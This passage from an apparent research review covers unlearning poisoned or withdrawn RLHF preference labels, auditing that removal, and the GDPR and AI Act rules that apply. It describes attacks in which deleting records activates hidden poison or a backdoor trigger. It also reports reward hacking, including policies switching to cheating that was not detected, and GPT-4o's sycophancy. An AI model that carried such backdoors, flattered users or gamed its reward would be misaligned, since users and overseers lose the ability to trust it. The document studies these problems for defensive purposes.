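|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 shards, labels placed at random | 5% | 92% | 92% |
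| 20 shards, grouped by annotator | 5% | 92% | 5% |
| Replay, labels in random order | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Replay, each annotator's labels kept together | 50% | 98% | 50% |

Grouping labels by annotator helps when the bad labels share a source, but it has to be done before training starts. It doesn't help when 50 people each withdraw one label.

### When the deletion request is the attack

All these methods assume that the retained set is safe to train on. The provider may have missed some of the poison, but an attacker can also plant records that cause harm only after others are deleted. Di, Douglas and colleagues showed this with image classifiers in *Hidden Poison* (2023). The attacker contributes harmful records along with others that cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the cancelling records. When the provider retrains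 without them, the classifier mislabels an image that the attacker chose in advance.

The altered images looked normal and had correct labels, so a person checking the data would probably have missed them. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed at any stage. The cancelling images hid a working attack at least 70 per cent of the time for four of the six network designs, and about 30 per cent of the time for the other two. Even a low success rate is a threat, because an attacker can try several versions privately and submit one that works.

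In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed collection of recorded episodes. They used two simulated walking robots and three learning algorithms. Before any episodes were deleted, a short burst of the attacker's trigger reduced the robots' reward by an average of 10.1 per cent. After the researchers deleted selected episodes of good behaviour and retrained from scratch, the same trigger reduced it by 33.5 per cent. An approximate unlearning method, tested in three of the six robot-algorithm combinations, reproduced 69 to 91 per cent of this increase in the trigger's effect.

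Wang and colleagues also deleted the same number of ordinary episodes as a control. The damage from the trigger stayed level or fell in four of the six combinations and rose only slightly in the other two, so the increase came from the specific episodes they chose to delete. The averages somewhat overstate the effect. In one combination, the robot's reward with the trigger barely changed, and the gap widened mainly because its reward without the trigger rose. The attack also required a large share of the data, up to 10 per cent in five combinations and 15 per cent in the sixth.

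Neither experiment used preference labels, but the same conditions may arise at companies that train on user feedback if users can both contribute and withdraw ratings. Wang and colleagues note that their attack fails if a provider deletes everything a contributor supplied instead of a selected batch. That policy seems sensible for suspicious accounts, but an attacker could split the two kinds of record between accounts. An honest person may also want to withdraw only one judgement. The provider can also compare the model's behaviour before and after each deletion, but it would notice the change only if it tested the right trigger.

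### The policy keeps what it learned

Correcting the reward model doesn't change the policy until the provider trains the policy again. The provider can start over from the fine-tuned model that existed before reinforcement learning, or continue training the current policy on the corrected scores. Continuing appears to take less compute, but the outcome depends on which model the KL penalty keeps the policy close to.

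In the trigger prompt example, suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model gives both answers equally often. Under the poisoned reward model, the best policy gives the reckless answer 99.75 per cent of the time, which is e^(3/0.5), or about 403, times as often as the cautious one. The corrected reward model scores the two answers equally. If the KL penalty is measured from the original starting model, the best policy returns to 50 per cent. If it is measured from the poisoned policy, the best policy stays at 99.75 per cent, because equal scores give no reason to move away from it.

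*IR³* (2026) proposes several ways to repair a policy that exploits flaws in its reward. One continues training on a cleaned reward with a KL penalty, and another also penalises the exploited features. In the example, a feature penalty that put the cautious answer ahead by 3 would exactly cancel the old bias, even with the poisoned policy as the KL reference. A larger penalty would make the policy too cautious, so, as with gradient ascent on a reward model, it is hard to know when to stop.

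Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning changes the policy only through the answers the policy writes, and here the policy writes the cautious answer about once in 400 attempts. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger, continued training may not correct this behaviour at all.

### How much survives corrective training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, tested how well further training repairs language models that someone has made unsafe. They trained chat models to answer up to 390 harmful questions, then trained two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on preference data that favoured safe answers. DPO was generally the most effective repair method, but it made Llama less capable. Repairs were often partial, and some models that had resisted the harmful training became less safe after corrective training.

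The damage also built up when Zhang and colleagues alternated harmful and corrective training on Llama for five rounds, using a method that combines imitating good answers with learning from preferences. The model gave more unsafe answers after each successive repair, and its general ability declined modestly. These models learned directly from examples, not from a reward model, so the results show only that reversing the training signal doesn't reliably return a language model to its earlier state.

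How long the damage seems to last also depends on what the provider measures. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained a model on insecure code, which made it misbehave in unrelated conversations, and then trained it further on secure code. The main measure of misbehaviour recovered within 35 training steps, but some other measures took much longer. A provider that stopped retraining when its main test looked normal would have left some of the damage in place.

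Reinforcement learning may make traits harder to remove. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model beneficial traits, then fine-tuned it to give bad health advice. Its score on a broader misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model trained without the reinforcement learning. Harmful traits learned from a poisoned reward model might resist correction in the same way, but the paper did not test this. The comparison also did not show whether the beneficial traits or reinforcement learning in general made the difference.

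Penalising bad behaviour without correcting the reward seems to work poorly. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), policies could earn extra reward by cheating. When the researchers penalised the kinds of cheating they could detect, the policies switched to kinds they couldn't. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) repeatedly patched loopholes that models had found in simulated rules, including rules on drug patents and credit cards. Exploitation continued for 100 rounds unless a patch repaired the reward function.

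Removing bad data before the model learns from it gives cleaner results. *Countdown-Code* (2026) filtered every example of cheating out of a model's fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning, and cheating then stayed close to zero for the whole run. This supports restarting from the fine-tuned model instead of repairing the poisoned policy. But if the same poisoned data was also used in fine-tuning, as in Dutta and colleagues' PPO experiment, the provider has to restart from an earlier model.

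### A fresh policy on the corrected scores

Training a new policy from scratch gets rid of the old policy's learned behavior, but the new policy will only be as good as the corrected reward model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The researchers repaired a faulty reward function, then used it to train new policies from scratch, which did nearly as well as possible in all three simulations. In the glucose simulation, however, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper also cites earlier work in which reward functions learned from human feedback failed to train new policies from scratch.

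One possible reason is that preference labels cover only the answers that an earlier policy wrote. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this in a small artificial example. The reward model ranked answers accurately near the initial policy but less accurately as the policy moved away, and the policy's true performance rose and then fell. The researchers then retrained the reward model, giving more weight to labels on the kinds of answer the current policy produces. After three rounds, the policy was close to the best possible.

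A poisoned policy therefore also affects honest labels collected later. Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers that the poisoned policy has written to the trigger prompt. Since 99.75 per cent of its answers are reckless, only about five pairs in every 1,000 contain one reckless and one cautious answer. Nearly all the others contain two reckless answers, so even entirely honest labels provide almost no evidence that caution is better. On the ordinary pair, where the policy gives the reckless answer 36 per cent of the time, 46 per cent of the pairs would contain both kinds.

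These later labels are not in the forget set, so retraining without the original poisoned labels keeps them. Deleting them would discard honest labels, so it is probably better to collect new ones on answers from a clean policy, especially for prompts on which the poisoned policy behaved badly.

### Traits passed on through generated data

Companies often train a new model (the student) on the output of an existing one (the teacher), which is called distillation. The student can pick up a teacher's trait even from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, have it write sequences of numbers, and filter out anything that refers to the trait. They then train a student on 10,000 of these sequences and test whether it names cats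 as its favourite animal more often.

Filtering out a poisoned policy's visibly bad answers may therefore not be enough to make its output safe as training data. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). This is common within companies, which may build many products on one base model. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's, so a test for the original trait could miss them.

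Preference labels can carry traits too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, an unbiased student model wrote number sequences, and a judge instructed to love a particular animal chose which ones to prefer and reject. Training the student on these labels made it like that animal more, and training it on the reversed labels made it like the animal less. In some cases the effect grew when the researchers repeated the process with the newly trained student. A provider that used a poisoned model to label new data could therefore reintroduce the bias into its retrained reward model, even if every pair looked harmless.

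*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the experiment closest to RLHF. Its student models wrote made-up syllables or numbers and learned only from a judge's scores, as a policy learns from a reward model. The judge was a language model that preferred one animal to another. Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, 17 showed a reliable shift towards the judge's preference.

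Most of the shifts were small. In one of these combinations, judges that preferred sloths to lemurs raised the likelihood of "sloth" relative to "lemur" by about 18 per cent compared with judges that had the opposite preference, but the animal the model named hardly changed. Kim and Choi repeated the tests with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and in some settings these traits did appear in the students' answers. They detected no transfer of animal preferences from judges built on a different family of models. A provider that needs an AI judge after a poisoning incident would therefore do well to choose one from another family, although Kim and Choi's judges scored text by the probability they assigned to it and were not trained reward models.

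Later training can strengthen or weaken whatever traits remain, so a provider can't assume they will fade as it updates the model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) planted flaws in models and then trained the models to be more consistent. In a base version of Llama-3.1-8B, this increased sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, by 19.8 per cent but reduced reward hacking by 16 per cent. In the instruction-tuned version, sycophancy hardly changed.

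### Going back to an earlier version

In April 2025, OpenAI undid a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, by restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

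Users had rated answers honestly and nobody had poisoned the ratings, but they sometimes favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring that version removed the update's whole effect on the model, and was far quicker than finding the responsible ratings, retraining a reward model and then retraining the policy.

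The rollback was fast, but it also discarded whatever was good in the update, including attempts to make better use of memory and more recent data. It did not correct the way OpenAI trained its models. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was also refining its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

A rollback works only if the provider has kept a version from before the problem began. OpenAI noticed within days, but a backdoor could go unnoticed through several updates, and by then the last clean version might be too old to use. Restoring it would not fix models already distilled from the faulty one. If a provider keeps the ratings that users gave a sycophantic model and later trains on them, the bias can also return through labels that nobody has marked for deletion.

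## Can an outsider check that a label was removed?

A provider that reports removing a label is claiming both that its method removes a label's influence and that it ran the method on this label. Either claim could be true without the other. Researchers can test the method on their own models by comparing the result with a model retrained without the label. It is harder to check that the provider ran the method, because an outside verifier usually sees neither the training data nor the training.

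### Why the finished weights can't settle the matter

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting the new model's weights cannot prove that a record was removed, because training with or without that record can produce the same weights.

In the fourteen-label example, deleting the four poisoned labels leaves a vote of eight to two, which gives a weight of 1.39. A vote of four to one gives exactly the same weight, so a verifier who sees only the weight can't tell whether the provider trained on all ten honest labels or left out five of them.

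Something similar can happen in neural networks because each training step follows the average gradient of a batch of records. A batch without the record in question can have nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they found substitute batches that produced weights about a millionth away from the originals.

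They concluded that unlearning is a property of the procedure and can't be verified by inspecting the weights. The provider has to use a procedure that removes a record's influence and give outsiders evidence that it followed that procedure. Comparisons with a retrained model are still good evidence about a method when the researcher controls the training, but they are much weaker evidence when only the provider knows how the weights were produced.

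The table lists the evidence a verifier could ask for, roughly in order of how much access it requires. A commitment is a short code that binds its creator to specific data or weights without revealing them.

| Evidence | What the verifier needs | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scores returned by the model | The disputed pairs and permission to query the model | The outputs resemble those of a model trained without the labels |
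| Planted labels | A secret list of labels inserted before training | Those labels no longer have a detectable effect on the scores |
| Internal representations | The old and new models, in software that exposes their activations | The model changed in a way specific to the requested records |
| Replayed training log | Saved weights, training data and suitable chips | The recorded steps lead to the recorded weights |
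| Cryptographic proof | Commitments to the data and the weights | The provider carried out the stated calculation on the committed data |
| Hardware attestation | A way to check the chip maker's signature | A known program ran on genuine hardware |

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) surveyed verification methods in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* and found no common standard. A model can pass one check and fail another, so a provider that chooses its own test can choose one that its model passes.

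### Scores and planted labels

Querying the model's scores on the disputed pairs takes almost no compute, and model size is no obstacle, since Feng and colleagues ran their membership inference test on a policy with 7 billion parameters. But *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed that a provider can pass tests that check only outputs, including the planted-label test below, without unlearning anything. Even when the provider is honest, a score means little unless the verifier knows what score a model retrained without the disputed labels would give.

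A verifier can get a comparison without retraining by planting labels. Before training, it picks 100 preference pairs that nobody else has labelled. It tosses a coin for each pair to decide which answer to record as better, submits the labels through rater accounts and keeps the list secret. After training, it guesses each planted label by choosing the answer the reward model scores higher. It then asks the provider to remove all 100 labels and guesses again.

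If the labels have no influence left, each guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right, whatever the model prefers, because the coin tosses were unrelated to the answers. The number of correct guesses then averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. There is a 6.7 per cent chance of 58 or more correct guesses, and a 4.4 per cent chance of 59 or more. A verifier willing to accuse an honest provider in at most one test in 20 would therefore make an accusation only at 59 or more correct guesses.

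Very low counts are also suspicious, because they can mean that gradient ascent overshot. To test for both kinds of leftover influence, the verifier could treat any count of 61 or more, or 39 or fewer, as a failure. Chance produces a count in either range 3.5 per cent of the time.

The guesses made before the removal show whether the test can detect a planted label at all. A fall from 90 correct guesses to 52 is evidence of removal, but a score of 52 both times is not. The planted pairs should also have no other labels, because these can mask the effect of the planted one. Suppose the verifier plants a label on a pair where eight of ten honest raters chose caution. The model's preference for caution becomes 82 per cent if the planted label favours caution and 73 per cent if it favours recklessness. The cautious answer scores higher either way, so the verifier would guess right only half the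 time even with the label still in place.

A test with 100 planted labels can easily miss a weak trace. If leftover influence makes each guess right 55 per cent of the time, the count reaches the limit of 59 in only about a quarter of tests. With 1,000 planted labels the limit is 527, and the test detects the same trace 93 per cent of the time, but the provider has to train on 1,000 random judgements.

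### From correct guesses to ε

The same guesses can test a certificate. Suppose that switching a planted answer changes the probability of any set of resulting models by at most a factor of e^ε, ignoring δ. Then the verifier can guess the answer correctly with a probability of at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is again 73 per cent at ε = 1. Certified removal usually compares the unlearned model with a retrained one instead. In that case, as Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo explain in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), two unlearned models can be 2ε apart, because each may differ from the retrained model by ε. The limit at ε = 1 then rises to 88 per cent.

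Suppose the verifier guesses 70 of the 100 labels correctly. With 95 per cent confidence, the true success rate is above about 61.5 per cent. This rules out any ε below 0.47 if ε compares models trained on the two planted answers, or below 0.23 if it compares the unlearned model with a retrained one.

The result is much stronger evidence against a certificate that covers the whole forget set at once. If the labels had no remaining influence, 70 or more guesses would be correct in about one test in 25,000. Such a certificate allows that outcome to be at most e^ε times as likely, so ε would have to be about 7 for it to happen even 5 per cent of the time.

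Sarmasarkar and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to test whether unlearning methods work. In each run, they trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, including a random half of 4,500 candidate images. They then unlearned those images and used the resulting model to guess which of the 4,500 candidates it had trained on. Further training on the retained set gave a lower bound on ε of 81.5, and gradient ascent followed by further training on that set gave 79.5. The highest bound, 142.5, came from a Newton-type method whose certificate assumes a convex loss, but the classifier's loss was not convex. An audit like this can therefore catch a provider that applies a certificate outside its assumptions.

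The noisy method that Koloskova had earlier developed with other colleagues gave a bound of about zero. This does not confirm its certificate, because the bound stayed near zero even when the researchers set the target ε to 100,000, which is too high to guarantee anything. The results also depended on the task. On a small text model trained on Shakespeare, gradient ascent gave a bound of only 0.17, so a good result on one kind of model is weak evidence about another.

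For most methods, the audit took 50 runs of training and unlearning to calibrate and ten more to measure. Training a reward model with 8 billion parameters would take about half an hour, as estimated earlier, so 60 training runs would take about 30 hours on one chip. Published tests have used much smaller models. The largest model in Pawelczyk and colleagues' hidden-noise test, which rests on a similar idea, was GPT-2.

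### What a pass cannot show about real labels

Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, point out that planted-label tests can't verify the removal of records that nobody prepared before training. The signal these tests look for may also disappear if the provider later fine-tunes or prunes the model.

Planted coin-flip labels share no pattern, so the model has to memorise each one separately. An attacker's labels may all favour long answers, and a model could forget all of those pairs and still score long answers higher. Poisoned records can also move the weights further than ordinary ones, so an update strong enough to remove the planted labels might be too weak to remove the attacker's.

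If the provider can't tell the planted labels from the real ones in the same request, the result is evidence about both, but only rough evidence. Suppose the provider skips 22 per cent of the request at random, and the verifier correctly guesses nine in ten of the planted labels the provider skipped. The verifier would then identify about 59 skipped planted labels on average, so the provider would pass roughly half the time.

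A verifier can also test inputs that are not in the removal request. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Really Unlearned?*, alter some training images so that the classifier mislabels a different image. They then request removal of the altered images and check whether the classifier labels the other image correctly again. For preference data, the verifier would plant labels that make the reward model reverse its ranking of a separate pair. That amounts to a small poisoning attack, so it would need the provider's consent.

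### Looking inside the model

Zhou and colleagues propose checking internal representations instead. Their verifier runs the original and unlearned models on the forgotten images and on an equal number of retained ones. It has access to the activations of intermediate layers, but not to the weights, gradients or training logs. Four measures describe how each image's representation has changed: which units respond most strongly, how far the representation has moved, whether its nearest neighbours are the same, and how closely it still resembles other images with its label.

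The retained images show how much the model has changed overall. The verifier repeatedly shuffles which images count as forgotten to find out how large a difference chance alone produces. It accepts the provider's claim if at least two of the four measures show a larger difference than chance would explain.

The main experiments used image classifiers as large as ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. When unlearning had taken place, the check accepted it in 98.9 per cent of requests to remove a whole class and 94.9 per cent of requests to remove individual images. It rejected more than 99 per cent of the false claims that the researchers constructed. One check on the smaller ResNet-18 took 4.4 seconds.

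These figures show whether the provider ran an unlearning method, but not whether the method worked. Zhou and colleagues counted four approximate methods as genuine unlearning, including Selective Synaptic Dampening. The check accepted about 98 per cent of the class requests and 94 per cent of the image requests that used this method, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found that it left much of the forget set detectable.

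The check can also accept incomplete removal. When the researchers left only three quarters of the requested images out of retraining, it still accepted 84 per cent of class requests and 65 per cent of image requests. Those rates fell to 7 and 4 per cent when they left out only a quarter.

If training adjusts only a reward model's final layer, removing a label exactly changes that layer's weights but not the representations below it, so the check would reject a provider that had removed the label. If training adjusts the whole network, removing a label that other raters support may change the representations too little to detect. The check seems better suited to backdoors, which can create their own features. It also needs the original model, which the provider may have deleted to protect the people who withdrew their labels.

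Xu, Zhu and Zhou reconstruct training samples from a model's weights before and after unlearning, then compare the two sets. Some unlearning methods based on fine-tuning appeared to increase the targeted samples' influence. On a reward model, this approach might recover the text of a pair, but the text alone would not show which answer the rater had preferred.

### Replaying the training log

A training log with saved checkpoints, like the one in Abdullah X's system, lets the verifier check the procedure. The verifier picks a step, repeats it from the saved checkpoint and compares the resulting weights with those in the next checkpoint.

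Storage is manageable for an adapter. Min and colleagues' 15,000 labels make 235 batches of 64, and their adapter takes up 84 megabytes, so saving it after every batch would take about 20 gigabytes. Saving all 8 billion weights each time would take nearly 4 terabytes.

Repeating only a sample of steps saves computation but is unlikely to catch the misuse of a single label. If the provider secretly used one withdrawn label in one step, checking ten of the 235 steps would find that step 4 per cent of the time. If it used 45 such labels, or 0.3 per cent of the data, they would fall in about 41 different steps, and ten checks would find at least one of those steps about 86 per cent of the time.

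Thudi and colleagues' argument also applies to logs. A provider with the genuine log might alter a few entries so that the removed record no longer appears, while leaving the weights unchanged. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) replied in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that existing attacks of this kind are easy to detect. They measured how closely an honest step can be repeated when rounding differs slightly between runs. In several kinds of network, including transformers, the errors in altered logs were often several orders of magnitude larger than those in honest repeats. A verifier that first measures the normal rounding error and rejects anything larger would catch these altered logs.

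According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta's team gives a stricter reply, that the verifier should accept no error at all because identical hardware and software should give identical results. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic as a general rule, since the original hardware may not be available. But Abdullah X's replays matched bit for bit at 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests that accepting no error is feasible for a run on a single chip.

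Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how common suitable substitutes for a removed record are. They considered all possible records whose gradient comes within a tolerance t of the removed record's. Under mild conditions, the volume of this set shrinks in proportion to

t^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of dimensions in a record and r is the number of directions in which changing the record barely affects the gradient. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times tighter makes substitutes ten billion times rarer. A dishonest provider would therefore need very unusual records, which statistical tests might pick out.

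This theory assumes that records vary continuously, which preference labels do not. Two raters who give the same answer to the same pair produce identical gradients, so one label can replace the other without any error. A verifier could probably detect this substitution by fixing the list of labels before training and requiring the log to use each retained label exactly once per pass. If one of eight cautious raters withdrew, an altered log would have to break this rule by using one of the other seven labels twice.

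### Proofs and trusted hardware

Replaying a log exposes the provider's data and model to the verifier, but a zero-knowledge proof does not. The provider publishes commitments to its data and weights, then proves that the weights result from a stated calculation on the data. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts such proofs to retraining after a deletion. Each record gets a hidden bit, 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it, which multiplies the record's contribution to the gradient. In the fourteen-label example, zeros on the four poisoned labels change the slope from 14σ(w) − 8 to 10σ(w) − 8. The proof shows that the provider used the corrected slope, without revealing which labels it removed or how many. Each later set of bits must keep the earlier zeros, so a removed label can't return. A variant that changes labels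 instead of deleting them would suit label flips, but it lacks this protection.

A proof of training does not by itself answer the objection from Thudi and colleagues, because the provider could still choose batches that suit its purpose. Wang and colleagues therefore select the batches with publicly verifiable random numbers that the provider can't manipulate. They don't resolve how to handle retained records that have nearly the same gradient as a removed one. This may not matter much for preference labels, since a properly retrained model also learns from other raters' matching labels.

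Their experiments covered a single training step with up to 50 records. Other researchers have worked with much larger models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the forward and backward calculations and the weight update in low-rank adaptation. For the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B, the proof took 249 seconds to produce and under 4 seconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a model of the same size, but that time covers only the forward calculation.

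Proving a whole training run takes far longer than the training itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds to prove one step on 2,048 tokens, and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof. With two 500-token texts per label, one pass over 15,000 labels needs about 7,300 such steps. At that rate the proof would take 34 hours, while the training would take roughly half an hour. A provider could wait that long for one disputed reward model, but probably not for daily deletion requests.

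Trusted hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware can produce an attestation, a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which an outsider can trace back to the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead below 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Those figures are for running finished models, not training them.

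Training large models entirely inside such hardware is still impractical, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026). In its system, the provider trains on ordinary machines and commits to the intermediate states along the way, and the protected hardware later repeats selected parts of the run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a trusted processor to spot-check calculations done by faster, untrusted chips. Because both designs rely on spot checks, they could miss the use of a single label. A reward model that fits on one chip might avoid this problem if the provider trained it wholly inside the protected hardware.

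An attestation identifies the program that ran but doesn't show that the provider gave it the right data. A proof covers only the data the provider committed to. If the starting network had already learned from the removed labels, a correct retraining run could pass both checks and still leave the labels' influence in place. The verifier also needs a record of how the provider trained the starting network, and a way to confirm that the weights it checked are the ones in use.

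## What standard of proof should oversight ask for?

The proof a regulator should ask for depends on why the label must be removed. For a poisoned label, the regulator mainly needs evidence that the harmful behaviour has stopped. A withdrawn label may never have had a visible effect, so the regulator needs evidence that the provider trained its current models without it. For a coerced label, the regulator also needs records of how the label was collected. Existing law covers parts of this but does not settle how a provider would prove that a label no longer influences a model.

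### Withdrawal and erasure under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; European Union, 2016) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time (Article 7). They can then have the data erased if the company has no other legal ground for using it. They can also demand erasure if the company used the data unlawfully (Article 17). The burden of proof is on the company, which must be able to demonstrate that it complies (Article 24).

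None of these articles mentions trained models. Under Article 7, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a provider could argue that it may keep a reward model it trained before the withdrawal. Consent may not be the legal ground, since a company that pays its raters is more likely to rely on its contract with them or on its own legitimate interests. If it relies on legitimate interests, a rater can still object under Article 21, and the company has to stop processing the rater's data unless it shows compelling grounds that override the rater's interests.

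A provider must tell the person what it has done within one month, or three if requests are complex or numerous. It might therefore be able to collect requests and retrain once a month, which would also make it harder to infer one person's label by comparing the old and new models. The provider can refuse excessive requests, but it must show that they are excessive. This would be difficult with the deletions that Marchant and colleagues designed to take a lot of computation, because each one looks like an ordinary request.

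A provider that has stripped its raters' names from the data may not have to erase their labels on request. Under Article 11, a company need not keep identifying information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify a person, the right to erasure does not apply unless that person supplies information that identifies them. A rater who kept a private list of tasks and times might be able to do this.

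### Is a preference label personal data?

These rights exist only if the label is personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Whether preference labels qualify is untested. The nearest precedent is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), decided by the EU's Court of Justice. Nowak, a trainee accountant, failed an exam and asked to see his marked script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, since the definition includes opinions and assessments. It added that the comments also relate to the examiner.

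An examiner assessing an answer does roughly what a rater does when choosing between two answers. But providers could also rely on the court's distinction between an exam, which is meant to establish how one person performs, and a representative survey, which gathers information that is independent of the people who answer. Preference labelling resembles a survey when the developer only wants to know which answer is better, but it resembles an exam when the contractor also uses the labels to score raters and decide who keeps working.

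A later ruling strengthens the raters' case. The EU's Single Resolution Board had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to Deloitte. According to the CJEU's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds them, so a regulator need not first analyse their content, purpose or effects. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* describes that regulation as very closely modelled on the GDPR.

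Nobody in that case disputed that the comments expressed their authors' own views. A provider could reply that a rater who applies a long rulebook is reporting what the rules imply, not a personal opinion. The court also held that coded data may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people behind it but not for a recipient that can't. A contractor that knows its raters' names might therefore hold personal data while the developer that trained on the same labels does not.

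*Nowak* also suggests when a rater could have a label corrected. An exam candidate can't use data protection law to fix wrong answers, because the exam exists to record them. But comments that don't record the examiner's actual evaluation are inaccurate data. By analogy, a rater could ask the provider to reverse a label that an attacker flipped or that a colleague bullied the rater into changing, but not one the rater merely regrets.

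### What regulators can order

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the heads of Europe's data protection authorities, advises them on models trained with personal data in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Because a model's parameters can absorb personal data, the opinion says authorities should treat such a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting anyone's data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. They must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion does not give a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

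This differs from the benchmark that unlearning researchers use. In the example with ten honest labels, the model gives a cautious rater's choice a probability of 80 per cent with her label and 78 per cent without it. Someone who has only the model trained with her label can learn almost nothing about her from it. That model might therefore count as anonymous even though her label still influences it, and the GDPR would then give her no right to have the label unlearned. This could change if outsiders had both versions, because comparing them can reveal her label.

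Authorities may also accept less testing for a reward model than for a chatbot. The EDPB says an authority might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, although authorities should consider unintended disclosure too.

If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part of the data set. If that is impossible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole data set or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. It can consider the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data, the cost, and whether the company could retrain instead. The opinion mentions unlearning only as one of several optional safeguards. Another is to wait between collecting data and training on them, which gives people time to withdraw first and needs no new technology.

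American regulators have required companies to delete models outright. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A 2022 settlement required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' permission. Nobody has tested this remedy on preference labels. Deleting a reward model removes any label it contains, but a policy trained on the model's scores may still reflect that label. Deletion would also be far out of proportion to one withdrawn judgement.

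The European approach has the opposite weakness, because a company could keep benefiting from labels it should never have collected. The EDPB accepts that if a company trains a model unlawfully and then anonymizes it, the original breach should not affect the model's later use, although authorities can still punish the breach.

### Poisoning and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses poisoning directly, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm CMS, Article 10 requires providers of these systems to use training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and resolve attacks such as data poisoning. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, points out that the Act gives little indication of what would be appropriate.

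These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) that was updated in October 2026. General-purpose models, which include most chatbots, have had their own rules since August 2025.

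It is unclear whether Article 15 would cover a reward model. The draft cybersecurity standard meant to support the article, summarised in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, covers attacks on pre-trained components used in training. A reward model fits that description when a provider uses it to train the policy inside a high-risk system, but nobody has tested this reading.

### Coercion in annotation work

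Reports of bad conditions go beyond the Guardian's account of raters bullied in consensus meetings and the complaint about students in Gansu. In 2023 Time magazine reported that a contractor in Kenya had paid workers less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI safety filter. The following year, nearly a hundred Kenyan data workers compared their conditions to modern slavery in an open letter to President Biden and accused American technology companies of undermining local labour law. The workers on the OpenAI project classified text rather than choosing between answers, so their case is evidence about the industry, not about any particular set of preference labels.

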